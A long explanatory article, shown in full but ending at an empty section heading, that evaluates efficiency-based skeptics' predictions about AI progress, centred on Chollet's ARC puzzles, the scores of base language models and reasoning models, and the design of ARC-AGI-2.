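# How Efficiency-Based Skeptics' Predictions About AI Progress Fared, 2019 to 2026

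## What efficiency-based skeptics believe and how their predictions can be checked

Efficiency-based skeptics doubt that AI is advancing as fast as its test scores suggest, or that it is as dangerous as others fear, because current AI systems learn less efficiently than people do. A person can learn a new card game in an evening, while a computer program may need millions of games to play as well. These skeptics care more about the amount of practice a system needs than the skill it reaches, because they expect a system that needs so much practice to do badly on any problem it hasn't been prepared for.

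The best known efficiency-based skeptic is François Chollet. While working at Google, he wrote *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet 2019), which formally defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills and introduced a set of puzzles meant to measure it. He and Mike Knoop, a software entrepreneur, later built a prize contest and a nonprofit foundation around the puzzles.

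Chollet, Knoop and others used the definition to make predictions about large language models (the technology behind ChatGPT, programs that learn from enormous quantities of text to predict how a text will continue). They also made predictions about the methods that would overtake these models, the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine with the full range of human ability), and how much there was to fear. Enough has happened since to check many of these predictions. For instance, Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that by December 2026 four teams had passed the contest's 85% winning mark on the second version of the puzzles.

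### Why Chollet separates skill from intelligence

Researchers have long meant two different things by machine intelligence. Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, described AI in 1968 as making machines do tasks for which a human would need intelligence. By that standard, a program that plays chess well has some intelligence. John McCarthy, another founder, cared more about machines that could handle tasks they had never seen. Chollet compares this split to the psychologist Raymond Cattell's distinction between two kinds of human intelligence: crystallized intelligence, which is stored knowledge and practiced skill, and fluid intelligence, which is the ability to solve problems one has not been prepared for. In 2019 Chollet complained that AI researchers said they wanted fluid intelligence but kept testing for crystallized intelligence.

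Chess shows how people can confuse skill with intelligence. Nobody is born knowing chess, so when a person plays it well, we can infer that they have a capable general mind that learned the game. The same inference fails for Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, because its engineers built its chess knowledge into it. Chollet argues that the intelligence on display was the engineers'.

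Engineers can give a machine skill in this way, by building in knowledge, or by supplying data. Chollet illustrates the use of data with a thought experiment about a lookup table that stores every situation it has met together with a good response. When a new situation comes up, the table finds the most similar stored one and copies the response. It has almost no ability to deal with unfamiliar situations, and more data does not improve that. Yet given unlimited examples it will master any video game, because every situation it meets will be close to a stored one.

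Chollet thought that the deep learning systems of 2019 (neural networks with many layers, trained to fit examples) were conceptually like this table. His favorite example was OpenAI Five, a program that beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after training on 45,000 years' worth of play. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players well below championship level found, within days, reliable ways to win. The program could also play only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

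### The formula

Comparing learners fairly therefore requires knowing what each started with, how much practice it had, and how hard the test was relative to that practice. Chollet calls these priors, experience and generalization difficulty. He measures all three by the length of computer programs, a measure from algorithmic information theory, the branch of mathematics that equates the information in an object with the length of the shortest program that produces it.

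Priors, experience and generalization difficulty are all measured relative to the shortest program that performs a task well enough to count as a solution. Priors are the fraction of that program that the system's starting state already supplies. Experience is the relevant new information that arrives during practice, added up step by step and divided by the program's length. Generalization difficulty is the fraction of the program that someone would still have to write, given the system's starting state and the shortest program that handles all the practice cases perfectly. The difficulty is zero if the practice program also passes the final test, and close to one if it is nearly useless there.

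In simplified form the intelligence of a system is then

$$\text{intelligence} = \text{average over tasks of}\left[\text{value} \times \text{skill} \times \frac{\text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}\right]$$

Value is a weight that the evaluator must choose for each task. For human-like intelligence, Chollet gives high weight to tasks that matter to people and none to tasks outside human life. Skill is the level of performance the system reaches on a task. The full version also weights each possible course of training by its probability, so a learner loses credit for the times it fails.

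Two hypothetical systems, A and B, learn the same unfamiliar card game, and both end up winning 80% of their matches against a fixed opponent. System A needs 10 practice games and system B needs 10,000. In this example, the game has a value of 1, the skill is 0.8, the generalization difficulty is 0.5, each system's priors are 0.1, and each practice game counts as 0.04 units of experience.

- A scores 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.8.
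- B scores 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.1 + 400), which is about 0.001.

A and B win equally often, but by Chollet's measure A is about 800 times as intelligent as B on this task. The ratio is below 1,000 because both systems also started with some prior knowledge, which counts in the denominator. B's ten-thousandth game still counts in full against it because Chollet counts what a perfect learner in B's position could have learned from each game, even if B keeps failing to learn it. A third system, C, whose programmer wrote the winning strategy into it beforehand, would score zero however well it played. It has nothing left to work out, so its generalization difficulty is zero.

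Nobody can compute this number for a real system, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for a task. Chollet hoped only for a workable approximation. He called the formula a useful perspective for research, deliberately tied to human tasks and human starting knowledge, and did not present it as the one true definition of intelligence. A test result therefore cannot refute the definition. It can only make the definition look less useful, for instance if systems that score badly by it turn out to do everything people hoped a general intelligence would do.

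The meaning of "efficiency" has also changed. Chollet's formula measures it by information. He mentions computing power, time, energy and risk as other resources a system could use efficiently, but leaves them out. The 2024 contest did cap computing power, at twelve hours on a single graphics processor. Knoop's reason was that without a cap, a program could win by trying every possible answer. For its newest test, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) adopted a third measure in *ARC-AGI-3*, the number of moves a player makes in an unfamiliar game. A system can be efficient by one of these measures and very inefficient by another, so a claim that machines learn inefficiently means little without a stated measure.

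### The puzzles

Chollet could not compute the formula, so he made a substitute, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). It is now called ARC-AGI-1 because two successors have followed.

An ARC puzzle includes a few pairs of colored grids, each made up of an input and an output. In one example from the 2019 paper, each input grid contains several small shapes, some of which occur more than once, and the output grid shows only the most common shape. The solver must infer the rule from the pairs and then draw the output for a new input grid. Other puzzles involve completing a symmetrical pattern, cleaning up a noisy picture, sliding an object until it touches another, or extending a diagonal line that bounces off an obstacle.

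The solver must choose the grid's height and width and fill in every cell correctly. It gets three tries and learns after each only whether its answer was correct. Grids range from one cell to 30 by 30 and use up to ten colors, and a puzzle has 3.3 example pairs on average. Chollet wrote 1,000 puzzles: 400 for training, 400 for public evaluation and 200 that he kept private.

Any test assumes some knowledge, and Chollet wanted to declare his assumptions in advance. He took them from the theory of Core Knowledge, which the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke and her colleagues developed to describe what humans understand at birth or soon after. According to these Core Knowledge priors, objects hold together, persist when hidden, and affect each other by contact. Some things are agents with goals. Small quantities can be counted and compared. Shapes have insides and outsides, can be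 turned and mirrored, and lie nearer to or farther from each other. The puzzles are supposed to need no other knowledge, so they contain no words, arrows, or pictures of cats or dogs. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* points out that a test in English would put both a person who speaks no English and a machine without English training at a disadvantage, and their results would not reveal much about the ability to reason.

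Chollet designed the puzzle set so that memorization would not solve it. Every puzzle has its own rule, so remembering old answers doesn't help with a new one. Three or four examples are too few for the kind of statistical pattern-matching that works with millions. He wrote most of the puzzles by hand because a competitor could have reverse-engineered a program that generated them. Neither the systems nor their developers could see the private puzzles, so developers could not solve them and build in the answers. In the board game Go, by contrast, a program can generate unlimited practice by playing against itself.

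But he listed weaknesses in the test. The puzzles might overlap enough to allow shortcuts. No study had established that a good score predicts anything outside the test. The evidence that humans could solve every puzzle was thin, because it came from only three people, all with high IQs. Each puzzle had been solved by at least one of them. He wrote that his larger claims about what a solution would mean were "highly speculative and may well prove fully incorrect", and recalled that researchers in the 1970s had expected a chess-playing machine to teach them a great deal about the mind.

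### The people and the foundation

Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, created Keras, a widely used library for building neural networks. All of the group's later arguments draw on his 2019 paper, though he has since revised his own forecasts.

Knoop co-founded Zapier, whose software automates work across thousands of other applications, and gave up his executive role there in 2022 to work on AI. In June 2024 he and Chollet launched the ARC Prize, which offered more than $1 million and required winners to publish their code. About two weeks later, in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Zapier's Mike Knoop launches ARC Prize to Jumpstart New Ideas for AGI*, he explained what had led him to the contest. He said models were catching up with people on most AI tests at an accelerating rate, and he had expected to find the same on ARC. Progress there was slowing down instead, which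 persuaded him that the field lacked ideas.

The contest became a nonprofit, the ARC Prize Foundation, in 2025, with Greg Kamradt as president. The Foundation designs new versions of the test and runs the major companies' models on them. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), its technical report on that year's contest, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all published ARC scores for their models during 2025. The founders therefore forecast scores on a test that they also build. They also have a stake in the outcome, since both work at Ndea, their own AI research company, according to the Foundation's leadership list. Still, the Foundation has promptly published results that went against them.

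A looser group of skeptics, with no ties to the Foundation, also argues from learning efficiency. For example, Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist for years, often points out that a teenager learns to drive in about twenty hours. These skeptics disagree about what intelligence is and what should replace current methods. They share only the inference that a system that needs far more experience than a person is further from human intelligence than it looks.

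### Four kinds of forecast

The definition most directly supports predictions of failure. If deep learning works like the lookup table, it will fail on tasks that are not close to any stored example. ARC was built to contain only such tasks, so deep learning should fail on it, even with more data. In 2019 Chollet wrote that ARC did not seem approachable by any existing machine learning technique. Knoop extended the claim to language models in 2024, when he said that scale alone would not produce AGI, and the Foundation still writes in its Y Combinator profile that AGI needs "more than just scaling up existing AI models".

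The weak point in that argument is the premise that deep learning works like the table, which is a claim about machines and doesn't depend on how one defines intelligence. Chollet allowed that methods derived from deep learning might one day generalize better. This makes the forecast harder to judge, because someone must decide when an existing method has changed enough to count as a new one.

Forecasts of success have weaker support. Chollet expected that program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a program that reproduces the given examples, would be the way to solve ARC. He sketched a solver that would generate candidate programs in a small programming language with the Core Knowledge notions built in, discard those that failed on the example pairs, and run the best three on the new grid. Knoop's 2024 version used a neural network to steer the search and made up the language on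 the fly. He doubted that language models "in their exact form" would be part of a winning system, though something like them might be a component. The formula requires none of this, since a neural network that learned quickly from three examples would score just as well. Chollet's preference came largely from the format of the puzzles, which give inputs and outputs but not the rule, as a standard program synthesis problem does.

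The definition doesn't help predict dates. Knoop used a colleague's rule of thumb, "the longer it goes, the longer it goes," meaning that the longer a problem has gone unsolved, the longer one should expect it to stay unsolved. Before the 2024 contest, he guessed it would take at least three or four years to reach the 85% mark. Two weeks in, he thought a score of 50% was quite likely by that November and said reaching 85% by then would surprise him. These forecasts are for a benchmark, and using them to date AGI requires two more guesses, about how fast new ideas will arrive and what will remain to be done once the benchmark is solved.

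Predictions about AGI also need to specify which definition they use. The Foundation means a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Many people in the industry mean a system that can do most economically valuable work. In a 2024 interview, Knoop said that current model designs might be "within spitting distance" of the economic version, but called for new ideas to reach the Foundation's version. So a person can be a skeptic about AGI in the Foundation's sense and still expect machines to take over most office work soon. Many arguments about whether the skeptics were right turn out to be about which definition to use.

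The last forecasts are about danger. In that interview, Knoop called the fear of superintelligence a "mythical story" built by reasoning rather than from evidence. He predicted that AGI would arrive in steps, each giving society time to look at what the systems could do and regulate accordingly. These forecasts connect to the definition because a system that cannot pick up new skills by itself should not surprise anyone much. But of the four kinds of forecast, this one follows least directly from the definition. A program that trained on a million break-ins can do real damage by breaking into computers while scoring close to zero on Chollet's formula. AGI could also arrive in steps, as Knoop expected, and still come too fast for regulators to keep up.

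### Marking a prediction

Judging a prediction fairly requires a dated statement in the person's own words, from a paper, a post or a recorded interview. Second-hand accounts tend to leave out the caveats. The date matters because it shows what was already known when the person made the prediction, and someone who predicted in 2025 what everyone had seen in 2024 should get no credit for it.

The statement must also be one that could have turned out false. For example, before the Foundation released its third test, it expected that machines would continue to need more moves than people to solve an unfamiliar game. It measured people's performance first to set the benchmark. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that this prediction had failed. By contrast, Chollet's remark that OpenAI "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years", quoted in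 Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (2026), may be true but can't be checked, because we can't observe how AI would have progressed if OpenAI had acted differently.

Optimists have to meet the same standard. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. Neither gave a definition, test or threshold, as the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes.

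A statement that passes both checks can be right or wrong. It is partly right if it has separable parts and only some came true. Near misses count as wrong, so a forecast of 2028 for something that happened in 2025 is wrong. A statement is unresolved if its deadline is in the future or the evidence cannot yet settle it. If no evidence could settle it, it is uncheckable, which is a weakness. Each statement is judged as originally worded, so if the Foundation replaces a beaten test with a harder one, the verdict on a forecast about the old test doesn't change. A forecast can also come true for reasons its author didn't have in mind, so the reasoning is judged separately.

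Suppose a fictional researcher, Vera Lind, writes on her blog in March 2022 that no language model will pass 50% on a puzzle test called Q before the end of 2025, and that the first system to do so will search for programs. In June 2025, a language model scores 58% on Q's private puzzles by writing several hundred short programs for each puzzle and keeping the ones that reproduce the examples. Lind's prediction can be checked because she made it herself, it is dated, and either part could have proved false. She is partly right, since a language model passed 50% six months before her deadline but did so by searching for programs.

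Small changes to this example would change the prediction's mark. If the model had reached 58% only on Q's public puzzles, which its training data might have included, the first half of the prediction would be unresolved until someone tested the model on the private ones. If Lind had written that language models would never really understand the puzzles, her claim would be uncheckable unless she had also said what observable behavior would count as understanding. If the only record were a colleague's memory of something she said at dinner, the prediction could not be marked at all.

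## The prediction that larger language models would not solve unfamiliar puzzles

Until late 2024, nearly all language models started writing their answers right after reading the prompt, without a long stretch of reasoning first. Researchers call such a model a base LLM (large language model), and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* gives GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 as examples. For about five years, companies improved these models mostly by adding training data and computing power, an approach called pretraining scaling.

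Chollet claimed that scaling up base LLMs would not enable them to solve puzzles unlike anything in their training data. He also made the broader claim that language models led away from AGI. He tended to argue for both at once, but they have held up very differently against the evidence since then.

### Why Chollet expected scaling to fail

Training a language model means adjusting its parameters, which are billions of numbers, until it predicts its training text well. Chollet compares the result to a curve fitted through a huge cloud of data points. Between the points the curve gives sensible values, so the model can handle a question that resembles many in its training data. Far from any points, the data doesn't determine the curve's shape, so its values mean little. As with the lookup table, more data makes the model more skillful but doesn't help it where there are no points nearby.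 Chollet calls this "interpolative memory".

Chollet thought that the model mostly stores short procedures, because it has a limited number of parameters and must compress what it learns. For example, a school problem might give the fractions of a class of 30 who are aged 11, 12 and 13, and ask how many pupils are some other age. In his view, the model retrieves a stored procedure for such problems and puts in the new numbers. He was willing to call that reasoning, but he doubted that a model could build a new procedure when no stored one fits. His example was the Caesar cipher, a code that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. He said that language models could handle shifts of three or five, which are common online, but failed at nine. A shift of nine is no harder than a shift of three for anyone who understands the method.

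Chollet's view was milder than the claim that language models only memorize. He accepted that compression gives them some ability to generalize, and that bigger models learn new patterns from fewer examples because they have more stored pieces to build on. But he thought these benefits didn't extend to tasks unlike anything the model had learned, so he could say that GPT-4 had a wider range of skills than earlier models but "the same degree of generalization".

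A base LLM might also fail at ARC because it usually receives each colored grid as a string of digits. Chollet replied that the grids are small and use only ten symbols, and that a model given extra training on some ARC puzzles can then solve slight variations on them. By his argument, the model can read the grids and represent the rules, so it must fail on other puzzles because their rules are new to it.

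### What he predicted, and what would have changed his mind

Chollet wrote in 2019 that ARC seemed out of reach for all existing machine learning techniques. He did not single out language models. GPT-3, which drew wide attention to scaling, came out the following year.

Chollet applied the argument to language models at length in June 2024. On the day the ARC Prize launched, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him and his co-founder Mike Knoop in *Francois Chollet, Mike Knoop*. Patel argued the side of friends who expected language models to lead to AGI within a couple of years. He asked whether the biggest model in a year's time would reach 80% on ARC. Chollet was "pretty skeptical" but said it might happen, since ARC had flaws that someone could exploit.

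When Patel asked what would change his mind, Chollet said "a critical mass of cases" in which a model adapts on the fly to a task that is truly novel relative to its training data. He said any other AI technique that could do this would impress him just as much. Patel later asked whether a model that reached 80% on ARC within a year would put the field on track for AGI. "Quite possibly, yes," Chollet said, as long as its developers had not trained it on material meant to anticipate the test.

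He said he wanted to rule out writing hundreds of thousands of ARC-like puzzles by hand, using a program to turn them into hundreds of millions, and training a model on all of them. Some of these would overlap with the hidden puzzles, so the model would be relying on memory again. He had no objection to a model that wrote and ran computer code.

Both answers depend on what was in the training data, which the leading companies don't publish. A company could therefore score above 80% without outsiders being able to tell whether it had met Chollet's condition. Knoop's threshold was easier to check, but passing it would have had smaller consequences. He said that if someone got more than 50% with a closed model (one whose owner doesn't release it), that would "probably update us", and the change he had in mind was to give contestants more computing power.

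Patel's best counterexample concerned a language with fewer than 200 living speakers. Google researchers had given their Gemini 1.5 model a grammar book and a dictionary of the language, and the model could then translate into it. Chollet assumed that Gemini had found a suitable template in its vast training data. He may have been right, but nobody outside Google could have checked, and he could have given the same reply to almost any surprising success. ARC was a better test for him to rely on because a model could clearly fail it.

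In the same interview, Chollet called language models "an off-ramp on the path to AGI" because they drew money and researchers away from other ideas. When Patel asked how soon an employer would notice that a newly hired programmer was a language model, Chollet answered, "Probably on the first day."

Their main disagreement was about what models would need besides scale. Patel said that even his optimistic friends didn't think scale was enough. They wanted to add training that rewarded a model for lines of reasoning that ended in correct answers, and they thought this was fairly straightforward and would take a couple of years. Chollet's intuition was that scaling up the memory was the easy part and the reasoning was "the very hard and unobvious part". He expected reasoning to need a different type of model, with an explicit search over programs at its core.

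### How base LLMs scored

Chollet already had some evidence from a 2020 contest he ran on Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions, partly to find out whether ARC had an easy shortcut. The prize money was $20,000. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that 913 teams entered and the winner solved about 20% of the private puzzles. The winning program used brute force, trying combinations of hand-written grid operations until one reproduced the examples. Chollet told Patel that contestants also tried GPT-3 on the public puzzles and that it scored zero.

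Four years later, GPT-4o scored 5%. Chollet summed up the period with these two figures in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, published in December 2024. The figures are accurate, but GPT-4o was not the best base LLM of its day. In September 2024, when ARC Prize compared several models on puzzles it keeps private, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 scored 14%. Both models did better on the public puzzles, where GPT-4o scored 9% and Claude 3.5 scored 21%. They may have trained on the public puzzles, which are on GitHub, or the public set may be easier.

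Making the models much larger helped little. GPT-4.5, released in 2025, reached about 10%, according to The Decoder's report of a talk Chollet gave that year. None of these models matched the 20% that brute force had achieved in 2020, although the two sets of hidden puzzles are not identical. Crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk averaged about 85%, though on the easier training puzzles.

In April 2026, the Foundation wrote that the newest base LLMs, as of that March, still performed poorly on ARC-AGI-1. Its founders had made the forecast, so scores would have made the statement more convincing, but it gave none. The statement does fit the earlier results. By then the puzzles had been public for more than six years, which gave developers many chances to train on them, deliberately or not. Poor scores in 2026 are therefore stronger evidence for Chollet than GPT-3's zero was in 2020.

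### Greenblatt's experiment

The strongest challenge at the time came within days of the interview, from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research. In about six days, and for around $40,000, he got GPT-4o to solve 50% of a sample of ARC's public evaluation puzzles. As Greenblatt (2024) describes in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, he asked the model thousands of times per puzzle for a short Python program that would turn each input grid into its output grid, rather than asking for the answer grid itself.

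1. Greenblatt gave GPT-4o the puzzle as images and as text. The text included the coordinates of each colored shape and, where input and output were the same size, a list of the cells that changed.
2. The prompt also contained his own worked examples of step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4o reasoned about the rule and then wrote a program, about 5,000 times for each puzzle.
3. His software ran every program on the example pairs and picked the 12 most promising ones that had failed. GPT-4o saw what these had actually produced and tried to repair them, about 3,000 times in all.
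4. The software ran the programs that reproduced all the examples on the new grid, and submitted the three most common answers.

He measured the 50% score on 100 puzzles he had not used for tuning, so its standard error is about five percentage points. With his first prompt and 1,024 programs per puzzle, the score was 25%. Better prompts and about 5,000 programs per puzzle raised it to 37%, and the repairs raised it to 50%. Each doubling of the number of programs added about three points. At that rate, he would have needed about 100,000 programs per puzzle to reach 50% without repairs, and about two million to reach 70% with them. He scored 72% on a held-out sample of the easier training puzzles.

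GPT-4o failed some puzzles for reasons unrelated to unfamiliar rules. It could not read the cell colors from images of grids larger than 12 by 12, and its programs were often off by one cell. Greenblatt's improved prompts, which described the grids better in text, helped about as much as generating eight times as many programs. This suggests that Chollet was overstating when he told Patel that unfamiliarity was the only thing holding language models back on ARC.

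Greenblatt first presented his score as a record because it beat the previous best of 34%. Commenters pointed out that the 34% came from the private puzzles. The same system, a small language model that kept training on each new puzzle as it worked, had scored at least 52% on the public ones. Greenblatt agreed that he would not have claimed the record if he had known. ARC Prize later verified a more reliable score of 43% for a version that wrote 2,048 programs per puzzle. That is more than eight times what GPT-4o scored by answering directly.

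Greenblatt then argued that reaching 50% on ARC seems to require learning at least a little about each puzzle, and that picking the best of several thousand programs is not what people normally mean by learning. If both are true, GPT-4o must have learned something from the examples while answering. Chollet had denied that language models learn this way. Greenblatt added that GPT-4o's learning was much weaker than a person's.

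Arithmetic supports his second premise. Choosing one program out of 8,000 supplies at most about 13 bits of information, because 2 to the power of 13 is 8,192, but specifying a ten-line Python program takes hundreds of bits. Nearly all the information in a winning program must therefore have come from GPT-4o's proposals, and choosing among random programs would have failed. Chollet could accept this and still say that GPT-4o was recombining pieces it had stored. But "memory" would then have to include writing a program for a new rule from three examples, if only once in a few thousand tries.

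Greenblatt also published forecasts with probabilities. He guessed that typical crowd workers would score around 70% on the evaluation puzzles, and used 70% and 85% as the thresholds for his forecasts.

| Condition | Chance of passing typical crowd workers | Chance of reaching 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Three top engineers spend a year and $10 million training GPT-4o further, and the result costs under $100 per puzzle to run | 70% | 35% |
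| Someone runs Greenblatt's method on a next-generation model with much better eyesight | 60% | 30% |

In his fifth forecast, he gave an 80% chance that next-generation models would substantially improve on ARC. This happened within six months, when OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing power. The four forecasts in the table are unresolved as worded, because they depend on experiments that nobody is known to have run. But models passed both marks so quickly with a different method that he seems, if anything, to have been too cautious.

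### Chollet's reply

Chollet replied that Greenblatt had done program synthesis. In comments that a reader quoted under Greenblatt's post, he said that anyone who generates many programs, runs each one to check it and keeps those that work is searching for a program. Such a search is difficult because the number of possible programs grows very quickly with their length. A language model helps by narrowing the search to the programs most likely to be right.

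Chollet had already taken the position in his reply before the result came out. In the interview with Patel, he said that adding a tool for running code to a language model was legitimate, and that the winners would combine deep learning with program search. The experiment also did not contradict the narrow claim, since GPT-4o scored only 5% when it answered directly.

Greenblatt objected that the reply was too broad. If any use of a Python interpreter counts as a hybrid of neural network and symbolic program, he wrote, then the claim that such hybrids are necessary is not interesting. He added that human programmers also do worse without an interpreter, and nobody concludes from this that evolution failed to make them intelligent. Another commenter answered that the claim could still be refuted if a language model got a high score by taking the puzzles as prompts and returning the solutions.

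This is a fair test of Chollet's claim. Base LLMs have continued to fail it. Reasoning models, which produce a long chain of thought before returning the grid, have passed it since December 2024, although people still disagree about whether a chain of thought is a kind of program search.

### Which claim survived

The narrow claim was right. Pretraining scaling took base LLMs from zero to somewhere around 10% or 15% on ARC-AGI-1 in about five years, and they seem to have stayed roughly there. Chollet's explanation held up less well. He told Patel that adding data and computing power did not increase a system's intelligence "one bit". Yet GPT-4o, which scored 5% in one attempt, reached 43% when it could make many attempts and check them, so it had more ability than its single-attempt score showed. A more defensible claim is that base LLMs can't reliably solve this kind of puzzle in a single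 pass.

The broad claim has mostly failed. The systems that solved ARC-AGI-1 are language models with further training in reasoning. In July 2026, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported 97.5% for that model on ARC-AGI-1. Even the Foundation, in *ARC-AGI-3*, credits reasoning at test time with giving "LLM-based systems" their first fluid intelligence. Chollet was right that pretraining lacked something essential. But he expected the missing part to be very hard to build and to need a different type of model, while Patel's friends expected to add it to existing models within a couple of years. OpenAI released the first version of o1, its first reasoning model, three months after the interview. Chollet was also wrong to doubt that a language model would reach 80% within a year, if o3 counts as a language model.

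The remark about the programmer has held up poorly too. It may have been a reasonable description of the models of 2024, but Chollet meant it as a claim about the nature of language models. By April 2026, his own Foundation was writing that AI agents would "transform software engineering and eventually most of the economy". The off-ramp idea could still prove right if systems built on language models stall before reaching AGI as the Foundation defines it, which nobody can yet rule out.

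Chollet's wording has narrowed. In October 2024, the summary at the top of *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (Knoop and Chollet, 2024) said that deep learning was "not enough to beat ARC Prize". A year later, the abstract for his talk *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (Chollet, 2025) said that "large-scale pretraining has plateaued on true generalization." The later statement is much easier to defend, but he made it after o3 had shown the limits of pretraining, so it doesn't count as a successful forecast.

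## Reasoning models from o3 to the end of ARC-AGI-2

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI previewed its reasoning model o3, which reached 80% on ARC. Six months earlier, Chollet had told Patel he doubted that a language model would do so within a year.

### What o3 scored and what it cost

ARC Prize tested o3 on 100 semi-private puzzles, which it keeps off the internet but has to send to a company's servers when it tests a commercial model. At OpenAI's direction, it used two settings. On the low setting, o3 ran six times on each puzzle, took a little over a minute per puzzle, and scored 75.7%. On the high setting, it ran 1,024 times on each puzzle, used about 172 times as much computation, and scored 87.5%. Each run averaged around 56,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly the length of a short novel. On the 400 public puzzles, o3 scored 82.8% on the low setting and 91.5% on the high setting.

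Only the low-setting score qualified for the public leaderboard, which had a $10,000 spending limit. o3's actual cost is uncertain because OpenAI had not yet set a price for it. ARC Prize first put the low setting at $6,677 for the 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each, and gave no figure for the high setting. If cost rose in proportion to computing power, the high setting would have cost around $2,900 per puzzle.

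ARC Prize has revised these figures twice. In March 2025 it switched to the price of o1-pro, an earlier OpenAI model, which raised its estimate for the low setting to about $200 per puzzle. At that price, the 100 semi-private puzzles alone would have cost $20,000, twice the leaderboard's limit, and the high setting would have cost more than $30,000 per puzzle. In December 2025 it switched to o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens, which lowered the estimates to $26 per puzzle at the low setting and $4,560 at the high one. Every version uses the same token counts for o3, 33.5 million for the 100 puzzles at the low setting and 5.7 billion at the high one. For comparison, ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per puzzle.

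OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles and gave no further details. The rules allow training on these puzzles because they are meant to teach the Core Knowledge priors. But ARC Prize had no version without this training to test, so it could not tell how much the training contributed to the score.

### Chollet's verdict and his forecast

Chollet published his assessment the same day, calling o3 "a genuine breakthrough" that could adapt to tasks it had never encountered. This was a large concession, since six months earlier he had expected reasoning to be the part nobody knew how to build. He still argued against scaling pretraining, saying that no amount of extra computing power would have got these results from GPT-4. He thought o3 succeeded because it searched for a solution while working on each puzzle.

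He also wrote that he did not think o3 was AGI. Even at the high setting, it failed about 34 of the 400 public puzzles, some of which he considered very easy for a person. He proposed that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for regular people but hard for AI.

His forecast was about ARC-AGI-2, the next version of the puzzles, which ARC Prize was about to release. He wrote that early data suggested it would still be a significant challenge for o3, "potentially reducing its score to under 30% even at high compute". He added that a smart human would still score over 95% with no training.

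Chollet made this prediction in his own words on a known date, and it could have turned out false. It covers only o3, so later models' results can't refute it. The word "potentially" hedges it, but a score of 60% would still have counted against it.

Unlike an ordinary forecaster, he had also seen some test results, and his own organization was still writing the test. If o3 had done too well on a draft, the designers could have swapped in harder puzzles. They had less control over how people would do on those puzzles, so the claim about humans was riskier.

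### How ARC-AGI-2 differs from the first version

ARC-AGI-2 came out on 24 March 2025. The format is the same, except that the solver now gets two tries per grid. It has 1,000 public training puzzles and public, semi-private and private evaluation sets of 120 puzzles each. ARC Prize uses the semi-private set to test commercial models and the private set to decide the offline contest.

ARC-AGI-2's designers dropped every evaluation puzzle that a program had solved in the 2020 contest, because brute force had been enough to solve them. They also balanced the difficulty of the three sets, and expected a system with no prior exposure to the puzzles to score within a point on all three. On ARC-AGI-1, models had done better on the public puzzles than on the hidden ones, and nobody could tell why. With balanced sets, a gap like that points to prior exposure.

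They then wrote new puzzles to target the weaknesses of the reasoning models of the time. ARC Prize (2025) described three in its launch announcement, and these are easiest to see with made-up examples.

- Some puzzles contain symbols that stand for something. A small key in the corner might show a blue square beside a red one, meaning that blue shapes should turn red. Models checked such marks for symmetry or tried mirroring them, but did not treat them as having a meaning.
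- Others combine several rules that affect each other. Shapes might fall to the bottom of the grid and then change color if they land on another shape. Models could reliably find one rule that applied to the whole grid, but struggled when rules interacted.
- In others, the rule depends on context. A shape might turn left if it has a frame around it and right if it doesn't. Models tended to latch on to surface patterns and miss what decided between the two cases.

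Scores were much lower on ARC-AGI-2. GPT-4.5, the base LLM that had reached about 10% on ARC-AGI-1, scored zero. The program that won the 2024 contest scored 3%, down from 53.5%. ARC Prize estimated that o3 on its low setting would score about 4%, based on puzzles that appear in both versions.

### How people did

ARC Prize claims that humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2. It tested about 400 members of the public in person in San Diego and paid them for turning up, plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. According to the *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report*, participants worked on 1,417 candidate puzzles, and their performance was not clearly related to any of the background factors that all of them reported.

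The 100% human figure follows from how the designers chose the puzzles. They kept a puzzle for the evaluation sets only if at least two people had solved it within two tries. Up to ten people worked on each puzzle, so one that only two of ten solved still counts as solvable by humans. The average participant solved 60%, which is the fairer number to compare with a single model's score, because a model gets no credit for puzzles that other models solve.

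The average still supports the designers' main claim, that they had made the puzzles harder for machines without making them much harder for people. The human average on ARC-AGI-1 was 64%, so people's scores fell four points, while the score of o3's low setting fell more than seventy. The comparison is rough because different kinds of people took the two tests. The 64% comes from a separate study of 1,729 crowd workers recruited over the internet, according to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The ARC-AGI-2 participants traveled to a test center and earned money for each correct answer, so they may well have tried harder than people working at home. If so, the new puzzles are harder for people than a four-point drop suggests. The post also notes that people could solve many of the old puzzles almost instantly, while all the new ones take some deliberate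 thought.

The half of Chollet's forecast that says a smart, untrained person would score over 95% is unresolved. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, so his figure is plausible. But the public's average score of 60% is little evidence of how the best solvers did.

### What o3 scored on ARC-AGI-2

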